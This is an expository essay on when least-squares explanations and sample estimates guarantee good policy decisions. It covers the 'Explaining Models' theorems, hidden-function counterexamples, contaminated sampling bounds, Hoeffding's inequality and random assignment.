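# Explanations estimated from finite samples: which assumptions restore their guarantees to decision makers

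## What an explanation can guarantee, and where sampling error enters

People often have to act on relationships that are too complicated for them to understand. The effect of a job-training programme may depend on age, schooling and past earnings in a way that no short formula captures, and the neural network that steers a self-driving car is even harder to understand. Analysts therefore supply something simpler, most often a regression line, which is the straight line with the smallest average squared distance from the outcomes. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026), a methods paper on policies whose effects differ from state to state, describes the fitted line as the best linear approximation to a real effect function that is unlikely to be linear.

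In their draft *Explaining Models*, the economists Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025) study mathematically whether such a summary is good enough for a person who must choose an action. If the analyst computes the line from the whole population, and the person cares about averages, the line is as good as full knowledge. That result no longer applies if the analyst computes the line from a sample, and people disagree about what to put in its place.

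### The decision problem

A decision maker picks one action from a finite list. The payoff depends on the action and on a state of the world, which consists of an input x and an output y. For example, x might be a person's age and schooling and y their later earnings, or x might be the weather on a road and y the net benefit of letting a car drive itself there. The true model is a function f that gives the output for every input, y = f(x). Yang and colleagues require f to be bounded and measurable, a weak requirement that still allows it to jump or oscillate. The data-generating process consists of the true model and the way inputs and observations arise. Inputs follow a known distribution, called the target distribution, and the decision maker wants the highest average payoff over it.

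The decision maker cannot understand most true models. They can understand only a far smaller set of intelligible models, such as straight lines or polynomials up to some fixed degree, each described by a finite list of coefficients. This set must contain the constant functions, and the main result depends on this requirement. An explainer is a rule that maps every true model to an intelligible one, called the explanation.

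Yang and colleagues require an explainer to return an already intelligible model unchanged. They also require it to be linear, so that the explanation of a 30–70 blend of two models is the same blend of their explanations. Least squares meets both conditions. They also list LIME and SHAP, two common tools for explaining AI models, as linear explainers.

Their leading example is a policymaker who chooses whether to introduce a treatment in a population. The inputs are people's characteristics. The output consists of y₀, a person's outcome without the treatment, and y₁, the outcome with it. The policymaker's payoff is y₁ if they introduce the treatment and y₀ if they don't. They make one decision for everybody, so they cannot, for example, treat only the old.

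This payoff is separable. In general a separable payoff has the form

u(x, y, a) = w₀(a) + x·w₁(a) + y·w₂(a),

where a is the action and the three w's are weights that may differ between actions. Inputs and outputs sit in different terms, and no term multiplies one by the other or squares the output. When the decision maker averages such a payoff over the target distribution, the only thing the true model contributes is its average output. For the policymaker that means the average of y₀ and the average of y₁.

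### A guarantee across every model that fits

Suppose x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the true model for the treated outcome is f(x) = x². The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3. The covariance of x and x² is 1/12, which is also the variance of x, so the least-squares line has slope 1. Its intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so the line is x − 1/6.

A policymaker who receives this line cannot work back to x². Every function of the form

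(x − 1/6) + c·(x² − x + 1/6)

has the same least-squares line, whatever the number c. With c = 1 it is the parabola x², and with c = 0 it is the line itself. With c = 100 it is a steep bowl that starts at 16.5, sinks to −8 in the middle and climbs to 17.5. There are countless others outside this family. All that the explanation does is rule out the models that would have produced a different line.

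Yang and colleagues therefore judge an action by its lowest average payoff among all the true models that fit the explanation. The explanation guarantees the action this payoff, and a decision maker who wants a robust guarantee picks the action with the highest one. The true models are not assigned probabilities, so among those that fit, a model that most experts would call absurd counts as much as a plausible one.

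The guarantee of Yang and colleagues is demanding because it has to hold even in unlikely cases. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use a milder standard. They also treat an explanation as information for a decision, but they value it by the expected improvement it allows on a specified task, which can be large even if the explanation does harm in some unlikely case.

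### Why least squares passes the test

The residual, meaning the true model minus its least-squares explanation, averages zero. If it averaged some other number m, adding m to the explanation would reduce its average squared distance from the true model by m². The shifted explanation would still be intelligible, because the constants belong to the set. This would contradict the fact that the least-squares explanation has the smallest average squared distance of any explanation in the set.

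*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives this standard fact for population least squares with an intercept, without assuming anything about the shape of the relationship.

If the residual averages zero, the true model and its explanation have the same average output. In the example, x², its explanation x − 1/6, and the bowl with c = 100 all average 1/3 over the interval. Under a separable payoff, the model affects the average payoff only through its average output. Any given action therefore earns the same average payoff under every true model that fits the explanation, even though the decision maker cannot tell which model is true. This is Theorem 1 of Yang and colleagues.

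Theorem 2 extends this result to a naive decision maker who takes the explanation literally, computes each action's average payoff from the line, and chooses the action with the highest average. Since the line and the true model give each action the same average payoff, the best action under the line is also best under the true model. The decision maker's regret, meaning the payoff lost by choosing an action other than the best one, is therefore zero. If everyone's outcome without the treatment is 0.2, the policymaker compares 0.2 with the line's average of 1/3 and correctly introduces the treatment.

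The guarantee can fail without the constants. If the policymaker understands only lines through the origin, the least-squares fit to x² is 0.75x, which averages 0.375 instead of the true 1/3. With an untreated outcome of 0.35, the policymaker would then introduce a treatment that lowers the average.

The published proof uses a single constant function, which is enough for one outcome. With two outcomes, least squares minimises the sum of the two squared distances, and each outcome needs its own constant. Suppose a policymaker can understand only statements of the form "both outcomes equal c". If the treatment raises everyone's outcome from 0 to 1, the least-squares explanation is that both equal 1/2. If it lowers everyone's outcome from 1 to 0, the explanation is the same, but the right decision is the opposite. An analyst would naturally run a separate regression with its own intercept for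 each outcome, which removes the problem. Yang and colleagues' Theorem 3, on sampling error, does include a suitable condition.

Theorem 2 makes the fit of a linear summary irrelevant to someone who has to adopt or reject a policy everywhere and cares about the average, since the line can be badly wrong at every input and still support the right decision. According to *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, whether the summary is worth estimating depends on how well the line fits the true function. That seems right for a reader who instead wants to know which states gain most from the policy.

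### Why the payoff has to be separable

Yang and colleagues call separability a strong assumption and say that both theorems fail without it. In the parabola example, suppose the policymaker cares only about people with x above 0.9, perhaps because they are the neediest. The payoff now multiplies the output by a weight that depends on the input, so it is not separable. Within this group, x² averages about 0.903, but the line x − 1/6 averages about 0.783. The other functions with the same line average 0.783 + 0.12c over the group. Since c can be any number, positive or negative, the explanation gives no lower bound on the payoff from treating.

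When a payoff depends on the square of the output, the error from using the line is less obvious. The square of x² averages 0.2, while the square of the line averages about 0.194. The difference is the average squared residual, which cannot be determined from the line alone.

The guarantee still holds for some payoffs that are not separable. Least squares makes the residual uncorrelated with every intelligible model. For a straight-line explanation, these models include x itself, so a payoff that multiplies the output by x would keep its guarantee. A richer set of intelligible models extends the guarantee to more payoffs of this kind, but a finite set of coefficients cannot extend it to all of them.

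### Explainers and estimators

Everything so far assumes that the analyst fits the line using the target distribution itself, which requires access to the whole true model. That may be possible when the true model is an AI model, which an analyst can run on any input, but it is rarely possible when it is a process in nature, where someone has to collect data. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish the least-squares explainer, which uses the entire true model, from the least-squares estimator, which uses only a sample. Both use the same formula, but the estimator takes its averages over the sampling distribution of inputs, which is the distribution of the inputs from which the analyst actually computed the explanation.

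If the sample in the parabola example covers only inputs from 0 to 0.9, the least-squares line becomes 0.9x − 0.135. The proof above still holds, but for the wrong population. The line and the parabola both average 0.27 over the range from 0 to 0.9, but over the full interval the line averages 0.315 and the parabola 0.333.

An error of 0.018 is small and has small consequences. If the untreated outcome is 0.2, the policymaker still makes the right choice. If it is 0.32, the policymaker wrongly rejects the treatment and loses about 0.013. When only one of the averages is in doubt, the regret cannot exceed the error in that average, so sampling error of a known and modest size would be tolerable.

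But the size is not known. Suppose the true model is x² up to 0.9 and x² − 10 above it, as if the treatment badly harmed the people at the top of the range. The sample contains none of them, so the fitted line is still 0.9x − 0.135, with an average of 0.315. The true average has fallen by 1, to −0.667. A policymaker with an untreated outcome of 0.2 introduces the treatment and loses 0.867.

An explainer with access to the whole interval would have returned a different line, 1.533 − 4.4x. This line fits the new function poorly, giving 1.53 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. But its average, −0.667, is correct, so the policymaker would have decided against the treatment after using it.

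The sample misses the tenth of the population above 0.9, so a drop of 1,000 there would not change the sample line, and the guaranteed payoff from treating has no lower bound. Yang and colleagues' Theorem 3 extends this conclusion to sampling distributions arbitrarily close to the target, so the problem is not limited to samples with such large gaps. Restoring a lower bound requires a linking assumption, which ties the sampling error to the data-generating process and so limits how large the error can be.

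A good fit within the sample is little assurance that a line holds outside it. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, prove that the population least-squares line depends on the distribution of inputs exactly when the true relationship is nonlinear. Two careful studies of the same variables can therefore find different lines, each correct for the inputs it covered. Buja and colleagues add that a nonlinear relationship looks more linear over a narrow range. For example, the least-squares line for x² on inputs from 0 to 0.1 is off by at most 0.002 in that range, but its average from 0 to 1 is 0.048, while the true average is 0.333.

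### Two sources of error, and how they become one

In the examples above, the output was an exact function of x, and all the error came from which inputs the analyst happened to sample. Real outcomes also contain noise: two people with identical recorded characteristics respond differently to the same treatment. Buja and colleagues separate the two sources of error using the line least squares would return if every outcome at the sampled inputs equalled its average for that input. Noise accounts for the distance between this line and the one fitted to the actual sample. The remaining distance, from the intermediate line to the population line, is due to the choice of inputs and vanishes if the true relationship is a straight line. They illustrate this second source with two five-point samples from the same noiseless curve, which give different lines.

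The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets the same decomposition as an exercise and has the reader prove that the two variances add up. For the parabola the sum is easy to work out. Let an analyst draw 100 inputs at random from the whole interval, and let each outcome be x² plus or minus 0.1 on the toss of a coin. The large-sample formula gives the average implied by the fitted line a standard deviation of about 0.0075 from the choice of inputs and 0.010 from the noise, or 0.0125 from both. (These figures take for granted that the draws really are random.)

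Yang and colleagues define a true model as a deterministic function, but they offer two ways to include noise. The first is to treat f(x) as the average output at x. This works for the payoff, which depends only on averages, but it leaves out the noise in the sample that an analyst uses to fit the line. The second is to add a random input ε, such as a coin toss, so that the output is an exact function of x and ε together. The decision maker's intelligible models can still use x alone.

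A general theorem allows this move for practically any kind of noise. *Generative Modeling* (2025), a review, presents it as noise outsourcing. A random output with any distribution that depends on x can be written as a fixed function of x and a number ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of x. For a single numerical output, ε = 0.3 returns the 30th percentile of the outcomes among people with that x. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) adds that one such number suffices even when the output has many dimensions, though the function may then be highly discontinuous. Yang and colleagues allow discontinuous true models but require them to be bounded, and normally distributed noise is unbounded. Anyone who wanted to restore a guarantee by assuming that the true model is continuous would have to justify continuity in ε separately, because the theorem does not establish it.

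Once ε counts as an input, noise comes from which inputs the analyst sampled. If 55 of the 100 tosses come up heads, the sample gives too much weight to one half of the range of ε, and its average outcome is 0.01 too high, even if the values of x are perfectly representative. The drop above 0.9 also has a counterpart in ε. Suppose that the treatment reduces the payoff of one person in a thousand by 1,000 units, for reasons unrelated to any recorded variable. The true average again falls by 1. About nine times in ten, a random sample of 100 people includes nobody of this kind, and the analyst then fits the same line as if the treatment were harmless.

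## The view that no guarantee survives without assumptions

A sample of 100 people will usually miss a harm that affects one person in a thousand. Theorem 3 of Yang and colleagues shows that drawing a better sample cannot ensure a robust guarantee without assumptions about the true model. For any required closeness to the target distribution, some sampling distribution meets the requirement but makes the least-squares explanation worthless, meaning that no action has a higher guaranteed payoff with the explanation than without it.

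### What the theorem requires

The payoff must be separable, as in Theorems 1 and 2. The possible true models must include every bounded measurable function, so nobody can rule out a function in advance as implausible. If there are several outputs, the decision maker must understand each one through a separate function from the same simple set, for example one straight line for the treated outcome and another for the untreated one. The proof relies on Proposition 2, which also assumes that the target distribution gives positive probability to every region of inputs.

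A single sampling distribution removes the guarantee for all actions and all explanations. The decision maker knows this distribution, because the worst case covers only the true models that would have produced the explanation under it. So the failure doesn't come from ignorance of how the sample differs from the population.

"Close" here is meant in the sense of weak convergence. Given a finite list of bounded continuous functions of the inputs and a tolerance, a sampling distribution is close to the target if the average of each function differs between the two by less than the tolerance. By this standard, a distribution that puts equal weight on 1,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 is close to the uniform distribution, even though the probability of landing on one of those points is 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

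This standard is lenient, but the theorem doesn't depend on that. Each distribution in the proof is the target with a little extra weight on a few inputs. If the extra weight is 1%, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.01 between sample and target.

### A function that the sample average cannot reveal

The proof is easiest to follow when the decision maker understands only constants, so that the explanation is a single number, the sample average. Let the target distribution be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the sampling distribution be 99% target and 1% extra weight on the input 0.5. Take a function g that equals 1 everywhere except at 0.5, where it equals −99. Under the target distribution, g averages 1 because the input 0.5 has probability zero. Under the sampling distribution, g averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

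Adding any multiple of g to the true model therefore leaves the explanation unchanged. Suppose the sample average is 0.3. The true model may equal 0.3 everywhere, or it may equal −9.7 everywhere except at 0.5, where it equals 990.3. The sample average is the same in both cases, but the population average is 0.3 in the first and −9.7 in the second. Larger multiples of g make the population average arbitrarily low. Each of these functions is bounded, as the theorem requires, but no single bound holds for all of them.

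The formula in the proof of Proposition 2 gives −98 at the added input, but the value should be −99. With −98, the sample average of g would be 0.01, so g would not be perfectly hidden. The error comes from giving the constant 1 a total weight of 0.99 in the sample, which omits the added input's weight of 0.01. Using −99 fixes the error, and a similar correction works for any number of coefficients, so the theorem still holds.

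Straight lines are no safer. If the extra 1% is split equally between the inputs 0.25 and 0.75, and g equals −99 at both and 1 elsewhere, the least-squares line for g in this sample is zero throughout. If the true model is the parabola x², the sample line is about x − 0.1669, and its average over the population is within 0.0002 of the true 1/3. Subtracting ten times g from the parabola leaves the fitted line unchanged but lowers the true average to −9.667. A policymaker with an untreated outcome of 0.2 then introduces the treatment and loses 9.867.

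Ruling out jumps would not help either. When the explanation is the single number, a continuous function can equal 1 everywhere except in an interval one thousandth wide around 0.5, where it dips to about −94. Its average is then zero in the sample and about 0.95 in the population.

Theorem 3 establishes only that some nearby distribution does this damage. Yang and colleagues do not work out which ones do, but the answer follows from their definitions. Every sampling distribution other than the target is damaging when the explanation is a single average, but a few are harmless when it is a line. The guarantee survives if the ratio of the target density to the sampling density is itself an intelligible model. Least squares makes the residual uncorrelated, in the sample, with every intelligible model, including this ratio, so the sample average of the residual weighted by the ratio is zero.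 That weighted average equals the residual's population average, which must therefore also be zero.

For example, suppose the sampling density is proportional to 1/(1 + x), so people with x near 0 are twice as likely to enter the sample as people with x near 1. The ratio is then proportional to 1 + x, which is a straight line, so the sample line has the correct population average for every true model. But an analyst can hardly count on the ratio being exactly straight, and even a slight departure makes hidden functions possible again.

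### Bounded outcomes and fuller data

A known bound on outcomes rules out values like 990.3, and the theorem's conclusion then does not hold for this kind of sampling error. Suppose everyone knows that outputs lie between −1 and 1. The sample average is again 0.3, and 1% of the sampling weight again sits on one extra input. If the output there is 1, the rest of the sample averages (0.3 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.293. If it is −1, the rest averages about 0.313. The true average must lie between these two numbers, so a policymaker with an untreated outcome of 0.2 can safely introduce the treatment. With half the extra weight, the interval would be about half as wide.

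Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, makes a similar calculation for explanations of machine-learning models. Li starts with a distribution on which an explanation performs about as well as the true model, then moves a share λ of the weight towards inputs where the explanation is wrong. If losses lie between 0 and B, the true model's loss changes by at most λB, while the explanation's hidden error begins to show. Li correctly concludes that a small shift is enough to make any single explanation go wrong, but the bound on losses also limits the harm. The shift can widen the gap between the explanation's loss and the true model's by at most λB, so a 1% shift adds at most 1% of the largest possible loss.

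This kind of error has remedies other than a known bound on outcomes. The explanation in the example is a single number, which discards nearly everything in the data. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, consider an analyst who knows the whole distribution of observed outcomes and that at most a given share of the observations is erroneous. They call the sampling contaminated when the occurrence of errors is unrelated to the outcomes of interest. The mixture of 99% target and 1% extra weight fits this description.

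Under contaminated sampling, the population average has finite bounds even if outcomes are unbounded, provided that the observed average exists. The lower bound is the average after deleting the largest 1% of outcomes, and the upper bound is the average after deleting the smallest 1%. If every observed outcome is 0.3, both bounds are 0.3. If 99% of the outcomes are −9.7 and 1% are 990.3, the bounds are −9.7 and about 0.40. The observed average is 0.3 in both cases, so a reader can distinguish them from the list of outcomes but not from the average alone.

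*Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995), published in *Econometrica*, reports the same finding. The 1992 paper explains why this finding is compatible with the familiar statistical result that a small share of bad data can move an average without limit, although the two appear to conflict. The familiar result describes how far data not yet observed could mislead us about a fixed population. Horowitz and Manski hold the observed data fixed and ask which populations could have produced them. Theorem 3 also holds the observed information fixed, but that information is only a handful of coefficients, which exclude very little.

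The finite bounds still require the analyst to know an upper limit on the share of errors. Horowitz and Manski quote a standard work on robust statistics for the view that gross errors commonly make up 1–10% of routine data. At 10%, the same procedure would delete ten times as many outcomes as at 1%, and the interval would usually be much wider.

The bounds also depend on the kind of error. In contaminated sampling, the sample contains everything in the target plus something extra. If the sample instead replaces 1% of the target with other people, the missing people's outcomes cannot be recovered from the data. Horowitz and Manski model this case separately as corrupted sampling. Without a limit on outcomes, the true average then has no finite bounds, even for an analyst who knows the full distribution of observed outcomes. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1 and the sample average is 0.3, the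 widest possible range for the true average is 0.28 to 0.32.

### Inputs that no finite sample contains

So far the sample and the target have overlapped almost entirely, but a real sample of 100 people doesn't overlap with the target like this. If inputs vary continuously, the 100 sampled inputs together have probability zero in the population, just as the single input 0.5 did. In the corrupted sampling model, the sample then leaves out 100% of the target, rather than 1%.

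This makes bounded outcomes much less useful. Suppose the analyst observes the treated outcomes at 100 inputs without noise, and they average 0.3. A function that matches all 100 observations could equal −1 at every other input, which gives a population average of −1, or 1 at every other input, which gives an average of 1. The true average could therefore be anywhere from −1 to 1. The same would be true with a million observations, or if the decision maker received the complete data instead of a fitted line.

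This argument needs only the setting that Yang and colleagues describe in *Explaining Models*, where inputs fill a continuous region and any bounded measurable function may be the true one. It also fits their definition of closeness, since 1,000 or a million evenly spaced points are weakly close to the uniform distribution. Their own proof uses a different argument, which keeps nearly all of the target inside the sampling distribution. A real finite sample is in one respect worse than the contamination in that proof, because bounding outcomes or inspecting the raw data limits the harm from contamination but doesn't limit what the function does at unsampled inputs.

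When the true relationship is nonlinear, the line an analyst estimates depends on the inputs. Buja, Brown and colleagues therefore argue in *Models as Approximations I* that the analyst can't avoid the problem by treating the sampled inputs as fixed and considering only the noise in the outcomes, as many textbook formulas do.

The problem disappears if there are only a few possible inputs. If x is one of four age groups and the outcome depends only on x, a sample with one person from each group shows the entire true model. But the problem returns if the outcome also depends on noise, because the random input ε takes a continuum of values and a sample contains only finitely many of them.

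Numerical integration faces the same obstacle, since computing an integral from finitely many values of a function means estimating its average. *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (2014) describes the problem as difficult for every deterministic algorithm when the class of possible functions is too large, and reports that randomised algorithms avoid the worst of the difficulty for certain large classes. The function that equals −1 everywhere off the sample is a threat only because it is fitted to the particular inputs in that sample. If the function is fixed before the inputs are drawn at random, most samples will expose it. Random sampling is therefore an obvious candidate for a linking assumption, but Theorem 3 does not use it. The theorem states only that a damaging distribution exists, not how often chance would produce one.

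### When every worst case is minus infinity

A critic can object that the theorem discredits the criterion more than the explanation. If the payoffs from treating and from not treating both depend on unknown outputs, both have a worst case of minus infinity, so the criterion can't rank them and allows either choice. If the untreated outcome is known to be 0.2, following the criterion always means rejecting the treatment. Most people would take this as a reason to choose another criterion.

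The criterion's recommendation does not depend on the data even when the guarantees are finite. In the case with 100 observations and outcomes between −1 and 1, treating guarantees −1 and not treating guarantees 0.2, so the criterion recommends rejecting the treatment, as it would have before anyone collected data. A sample average of 0.9 instead of 0.3 would not change the guarantees or the recommendation.

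The data don't matter under a regret criterion either. If the policymaker treats, the true average could be −1, for a regret of 1.2, and if the policymaker does not, it could be 1, for a regret of 0.8. A policymaker who minimizes maximum regret therefore rejects the treatment. If the untreated outcome were −0.2 instead of 0.2, the two regrets would be reversed and the same policymaker would introduce it. The choice depends only on the untreated outcome and the limits of the scale.

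The critic is right that a treatment that does well for exactly the 100 people in a study and as badly as possible for everyone else is absurd, and that no sensible policymaker would reject a programme because of that possibility. But to exclude it, the policymaker has to believe something about the true model, such as that similar people respond similarly, or about how the 100 people came to be in the study. Either belief is a linking assumption. The fact that people hold and use such beliefs doesn't show that the data would be informative without them.

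### Nonparametric estimates

Perhaps a regression line fails because its two coefficients cannot describe a complicated function. A nonparametric estimate has no fixed number of coefficients. A kernel estimator, for example, predicts the outcome at each input by averaging the outcomes observed at nearby inputs, so it can follow a curve of almost any shape.

Yang and colleagues exempt nonparametric methods from their negative results. In their account, a least-squares line projects the true model onto a finite-dimensional set, whereas a nonparametric method projects it onto an infinite-dimensional one and gives an answer that people cannot easily interpret. Theorem 3 and their later theorems on worst-case inputs and ambiguous input distributions depend on the difference in dimension between true and intelligible models. Yang and colleagues infer that nonparametric estimates can be useful without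 assumptions about the form of the relationship.

Their only example, though, assumes no sampling error, so the kernel estimate equals the true model and the example doesn't cover estimates from finite samples. An estimate from 100 people, however flexible, depends on the true model only through 100 outcomes. Two functions that agree at the sampled inputs give the same kernel estimate, even if one equals −1 everywhere else and the other equals 1. The dimensional argument therefore also applies to the nonparametric estimate, with 100 numbers in place of two.

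According to *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021), even when observations are independent draws from the same distribution, nonparametric regression cannot estimate the average outcome at a given input without smoothness conditions and a limit on how often extreme outcomes occur. People still use these methods because they often need such averages.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) uses a contamination argument much like the hidden-function argument. A few people with extreme outcomes, like the one in a thousand whom the treatment harms, can shift the average even though most samples miss them. A confidence interval that is reliable whether or not such people exist must cover both averages. If outcomes have no limit, the rare ones can be arbitrarily extreme, so the interval for the average at a given input must have infinite expected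 length. Even for yes-or-no outcomes, where the average is a probability between 0 and 1, the interval does not shrink to zero however large the sample grows.

The obstacle is again the number of possible inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, shows that shrinking intervals for the true curve are possible when inputs are discrete and impossible when no single input has positive probability. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show that such intervals exist if and only if the effective number of possible inputs is smaller than the square of the sample size. With 1,000 people, the limit is on the order of a million inputs. A table of age in years by years of schooling falls far below that, but age, schooling and past earnings to the nearest dollar could easily exceed it.

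These results apply to the height of the curve at particular inputs, but a decision maker who cares about the population average doesn't need to know those heights. With bounded outcomes and random draws, the average is much easier to estimate than the curve. The flexibility of the curve therefore isn't enough to justify nonparametric methods. Any guarantees they provide from a sample come from the random draws and from assumptions such as smoothness, which could also support guarantees for a regression line.

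### Reduced-form estimates

Theorem 3 bears most directly on what economists call reduced-form estimation, in which an analyst reports a linear approximation and makes no structural assumptions (assumptions about the form of the true relationship). For example, the analyst may estimate the average effect of a programme without claiming anything about how the effect varies with age or schooling. Yang and colleagues find this approach justified when there is no sampling error and the decision maker cares about the average, because Theorem 2 then makes structural assumptions unnecessary. They argue that the approach is no longer justified when there is sampling error.

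They add that such analysts may appeal to the central limit theorem to avoid assuming a distribution for the sampling error. Under this theorem, the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed whatever the shape of the underlying distribution, so the analyst need not assume that individual outcomes are normal. But the theorem's usual form requires independent draws and outcomes with finite variance, and the result describes the target population only if the draws come from that population. None of these conditions follows from the data in the sense that Theorem 3 requires. Most reduced-form studies therefore already rely on an assumption about the sampling error, whether or not they state it.

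Yang and colleagues conclude that least-squares estimates can help a decision maker only when combined with assumptions about the form of the relationship, the sampling error, or both.

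## The view that random sampling is enough

Statisticians who rely on design-based guarantees accept that, for any sample, there is some possible model that would make it misleading if true. They reply that the true model was fixed before anyone drew the sample. If the analyst draws the sample by a chance mechanism with known probabilities, it misleads only when the draw happens to select unrepresentative inputs, which is unlikely for any given model. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces this view to Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher, who treated people's outcomes as fixed and random assignment as the only source of chance.

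### Every sample misleads about something

Suppose a treatment helps 10 of 20 people, and an analyst picks 10 of the 20 at random to estimate the share it helps. There are 184,756 possible samples. In 4,252 of them, or 2.3%, the treatment helps at most two or at least eight of the ten people, so the sample share is wrong by 0.3 or more.

This count is the same whichever ten people the treatment helps. But for any ten people the analyst might pick, there is a possible true model in which the treatment helps exactly those ten and nobody else. A critic who sees the sample before choosing a model can therefore always find one under which the sample is misleading. If the critic has to name the model before the draw, the sample will be misleading under that model 2.3% of the time.

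Theorem 3 of Yang and colleagues lets the critic choose last. It starts from one unfavourable sampling distribution and then looks for the worst model that fits the explanation. Design-based statisticians reverse the order. Let f be any true model with outputs between 0 and 1, let the inputs vary continuously, and let the error be the distance between the sample average and the true average. Two statements are then true together:

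- For every f, the probability that the error exceeds ε is small.
- The probability that the error exceeds ε for some f is 1.

The second holds for any ε below 1, because some function equals 0 at every sampled input and 1 everywhere else. But if that function had been the true model before the sample was drawn, a random draw would have had to pick exactly the few inputs where it equals 0.

### How unlikely a misleading sample is

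Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality quantifies "small". Suppose an analyst draws n inputs independently from the target distribution and observes outputs y₁, …, yₙ, all between 0 and 1. Let m be the true average.

For any positive number λ, the sample average exceeds m by at least ε exactly when exp(λ·Σ(yᵢ − m)) is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches a positive level L with probability at most its mean divided by L. The probability that the sample average exceeds m by at least ε is therefore at most the mean of exp(λ·Σ(yᵢ − m)) divided by exp(λnε).

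Because the draws are independent, that mean is a product of n equal factors, each the mean of exp(λ(y − m)) for a single draw. The logarithm of each factor is zero at λ = 0, and so is its slope. At every λ, the logarithm's second derivative is the variance of some random quantity between 0 and 1, so it is at most 1/4. The logarithm is therefore at most λ²/8. This is Hoeffding's lemma.

Putting these together, the probability is at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). The choice λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

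P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 draws, the sample average is therefore within about 0.043 of the truth with at least 95% probability. With 100 draws, the margin grows to about 0.136.

The derivation does not depend on the shape of the true model, so the function can jump or oscillate to any degree. Noise needs no separate treatment, because an analyst who draws people at random also draws their values of ε, the random input that stands for noise. The derivation does require outcomes to be bounded, here between 0 and 1. The usual formula based on the central limit theorem would give at most 0.031 instead of 0.043, but it is an approximation, whereas Hoeffding's bound holds exactly at every sample size.

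An analyst can also use one sample to estimate several averages, such as the outputs of 100 different actions. Adding up the 100 small probabilities of a large error replaces ln 40 with ln 4,000, and all 100 estimates are then within 0.064 of the true averages with 95% probability. The sample size needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of averages, so one sample can cover a long list, but no sample is large enough to cover all bounded functions.

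### What the policymaker gets

Suppose 1,000 randomly drawn people have an average outcome of 0.3 when treated, and the untreated outcome is known to be 0.2. Unless the draw was one of the unlucky 5%, the true average with treatment is at least 0.257, so the treatment is worth introducing.

The result for regret also changes when it is evaluated before the sample is drawn. A policymaker who saw the sample first and then minimised the largest possible regret ended up ignoring the data. Suppose the policymaker instead commits in advance to introducing the treatment if the sample average exceeds the known untreated outcome. If the true average differs from the untreated outcome by Δ, a wrong choice has regret Δ and happens with probability at most exp(−2nΔ²). Expected regret is therefore at most Δ exp(−2nΔ²). A larger Δ makes a wrong choice worse but less likely, and the bound is greatest when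 Δ is 1/(2√n), where it equals about 0.303/√n. With 1,000 draws, expected regret is below 0.01 under every true model.

This way of judging a rule belongs to statistical decision theory, the tradition of Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage. Yang and colleagues distinguish their baseline analysis from that tradition because their analysis has no sampling error. The 0.01 is an average over all the samples the analyst might have drawn, and Bayesians object that the policymaker has only one of them.

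### Why a sceptic asks for a random draw

Random sampling is an inefficient way to learn about a smooth function. An analyst can estimate the average of x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.00001 by using the midpoints of 100 equal intervals, whereas 100 random inputs typically give an error of about 0.03. An analyst who is sure that the true model is smooth is therefore better off choosing the inputs deliberately.

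But the policymaker may not share the analyst's confidence. Once the analyst announces the 100 midpoints, a sceptic can name a function built around those inputs, and the data cannot rule it out. If the analyst commits to a random draw instead, the sceptic cannot name such a function in advance. Random sampling is somewhat less accurate under the models the analyst believes in, but its guarantee covers the models that the audience worries about.

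*A Theory of Experimenters* (2020), by Banerjee, Chassang, Montero and Snowberg, examines why experimenters with an audience to convince randomise at all. Yang and colleagues cite it among work on experimental design that complements their own.

### What a randomly sampled line estimates

So far the policymaker has used the sample average, but an explanation is usually a fitted line. Under random sampling, the fitted line estimates the population least-squares line, whether or not the true model is linear. In *Models as Approximations*, Buja and colleagues defend interpreting the coefficients as a description of the best linear approximation under the distribution of inputs that the analyst sampled. For the parabola, this line is x − 1/6.

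A least-squares line with an intercept equals the average sampled output at the average sampled input. So if the analyst reports the average input along with the line, the policymaker can read off the average output, and Hoeffding's bound applies to that average unchanged.

A policymaker who averages the line over the target distribution gets a slightly different number. The difference is the slope times the gap between the population's average input and the sample's. When outputs lie between 0 and 1, the slope cannot be steeper than 0.5 divided by the standard deviation of the sampled inputs. Suppose the 1,000 sampled inputs average 0.51 instead of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.289. The difference is then at most 0.017, and the average of the line is within about 0.06 of the truth with 95% probability. These bounds require no assumption about the shape of the true model, and the analyst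 can compute the 0.017 from the inputs alone.

In practice the fitted line often gives a better estimate than the plain average, although that figure suggests the opposite because it allows for the worst possible slope. With 100 random draws from the noiseless parabola, the sample average has a standard deviation of about 0.030, and the average of the fitted line has one of about 0.0075. If the draw includes too many high values of x, the sample average comes out too high. The line corrects for most of the excess, and it only has to follow the general upward trend to do so.

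None of this fixes an unsuitable explanation. The population line misleads a policymaker who cares only about people with x above 0.9, and a larger random sample only brings the estimate closer to that line.

### Random assignment as a kind of sampling

Estimating the effect of a treatment poses a further difficulty, because each person either receives it or doesn't, and the analyst sees only one of the two outcomes. Random assignment turns this into a sampling problem. If the experimenter picks 500 of 1,000 people at random for treatment, their outcomes are a random sample of the 1,000 outcomes that would occur if everyone were treated. The other 500 people's outcomes are a random sample of those that would occur if no one were. *The Statistical Compass* shows that, because everyone has the same chance of ending up in either group, the difference between the two group averages is an unbiased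 estimate of the average effect among the 1,000, i.e. correct on average over all possible assignments.

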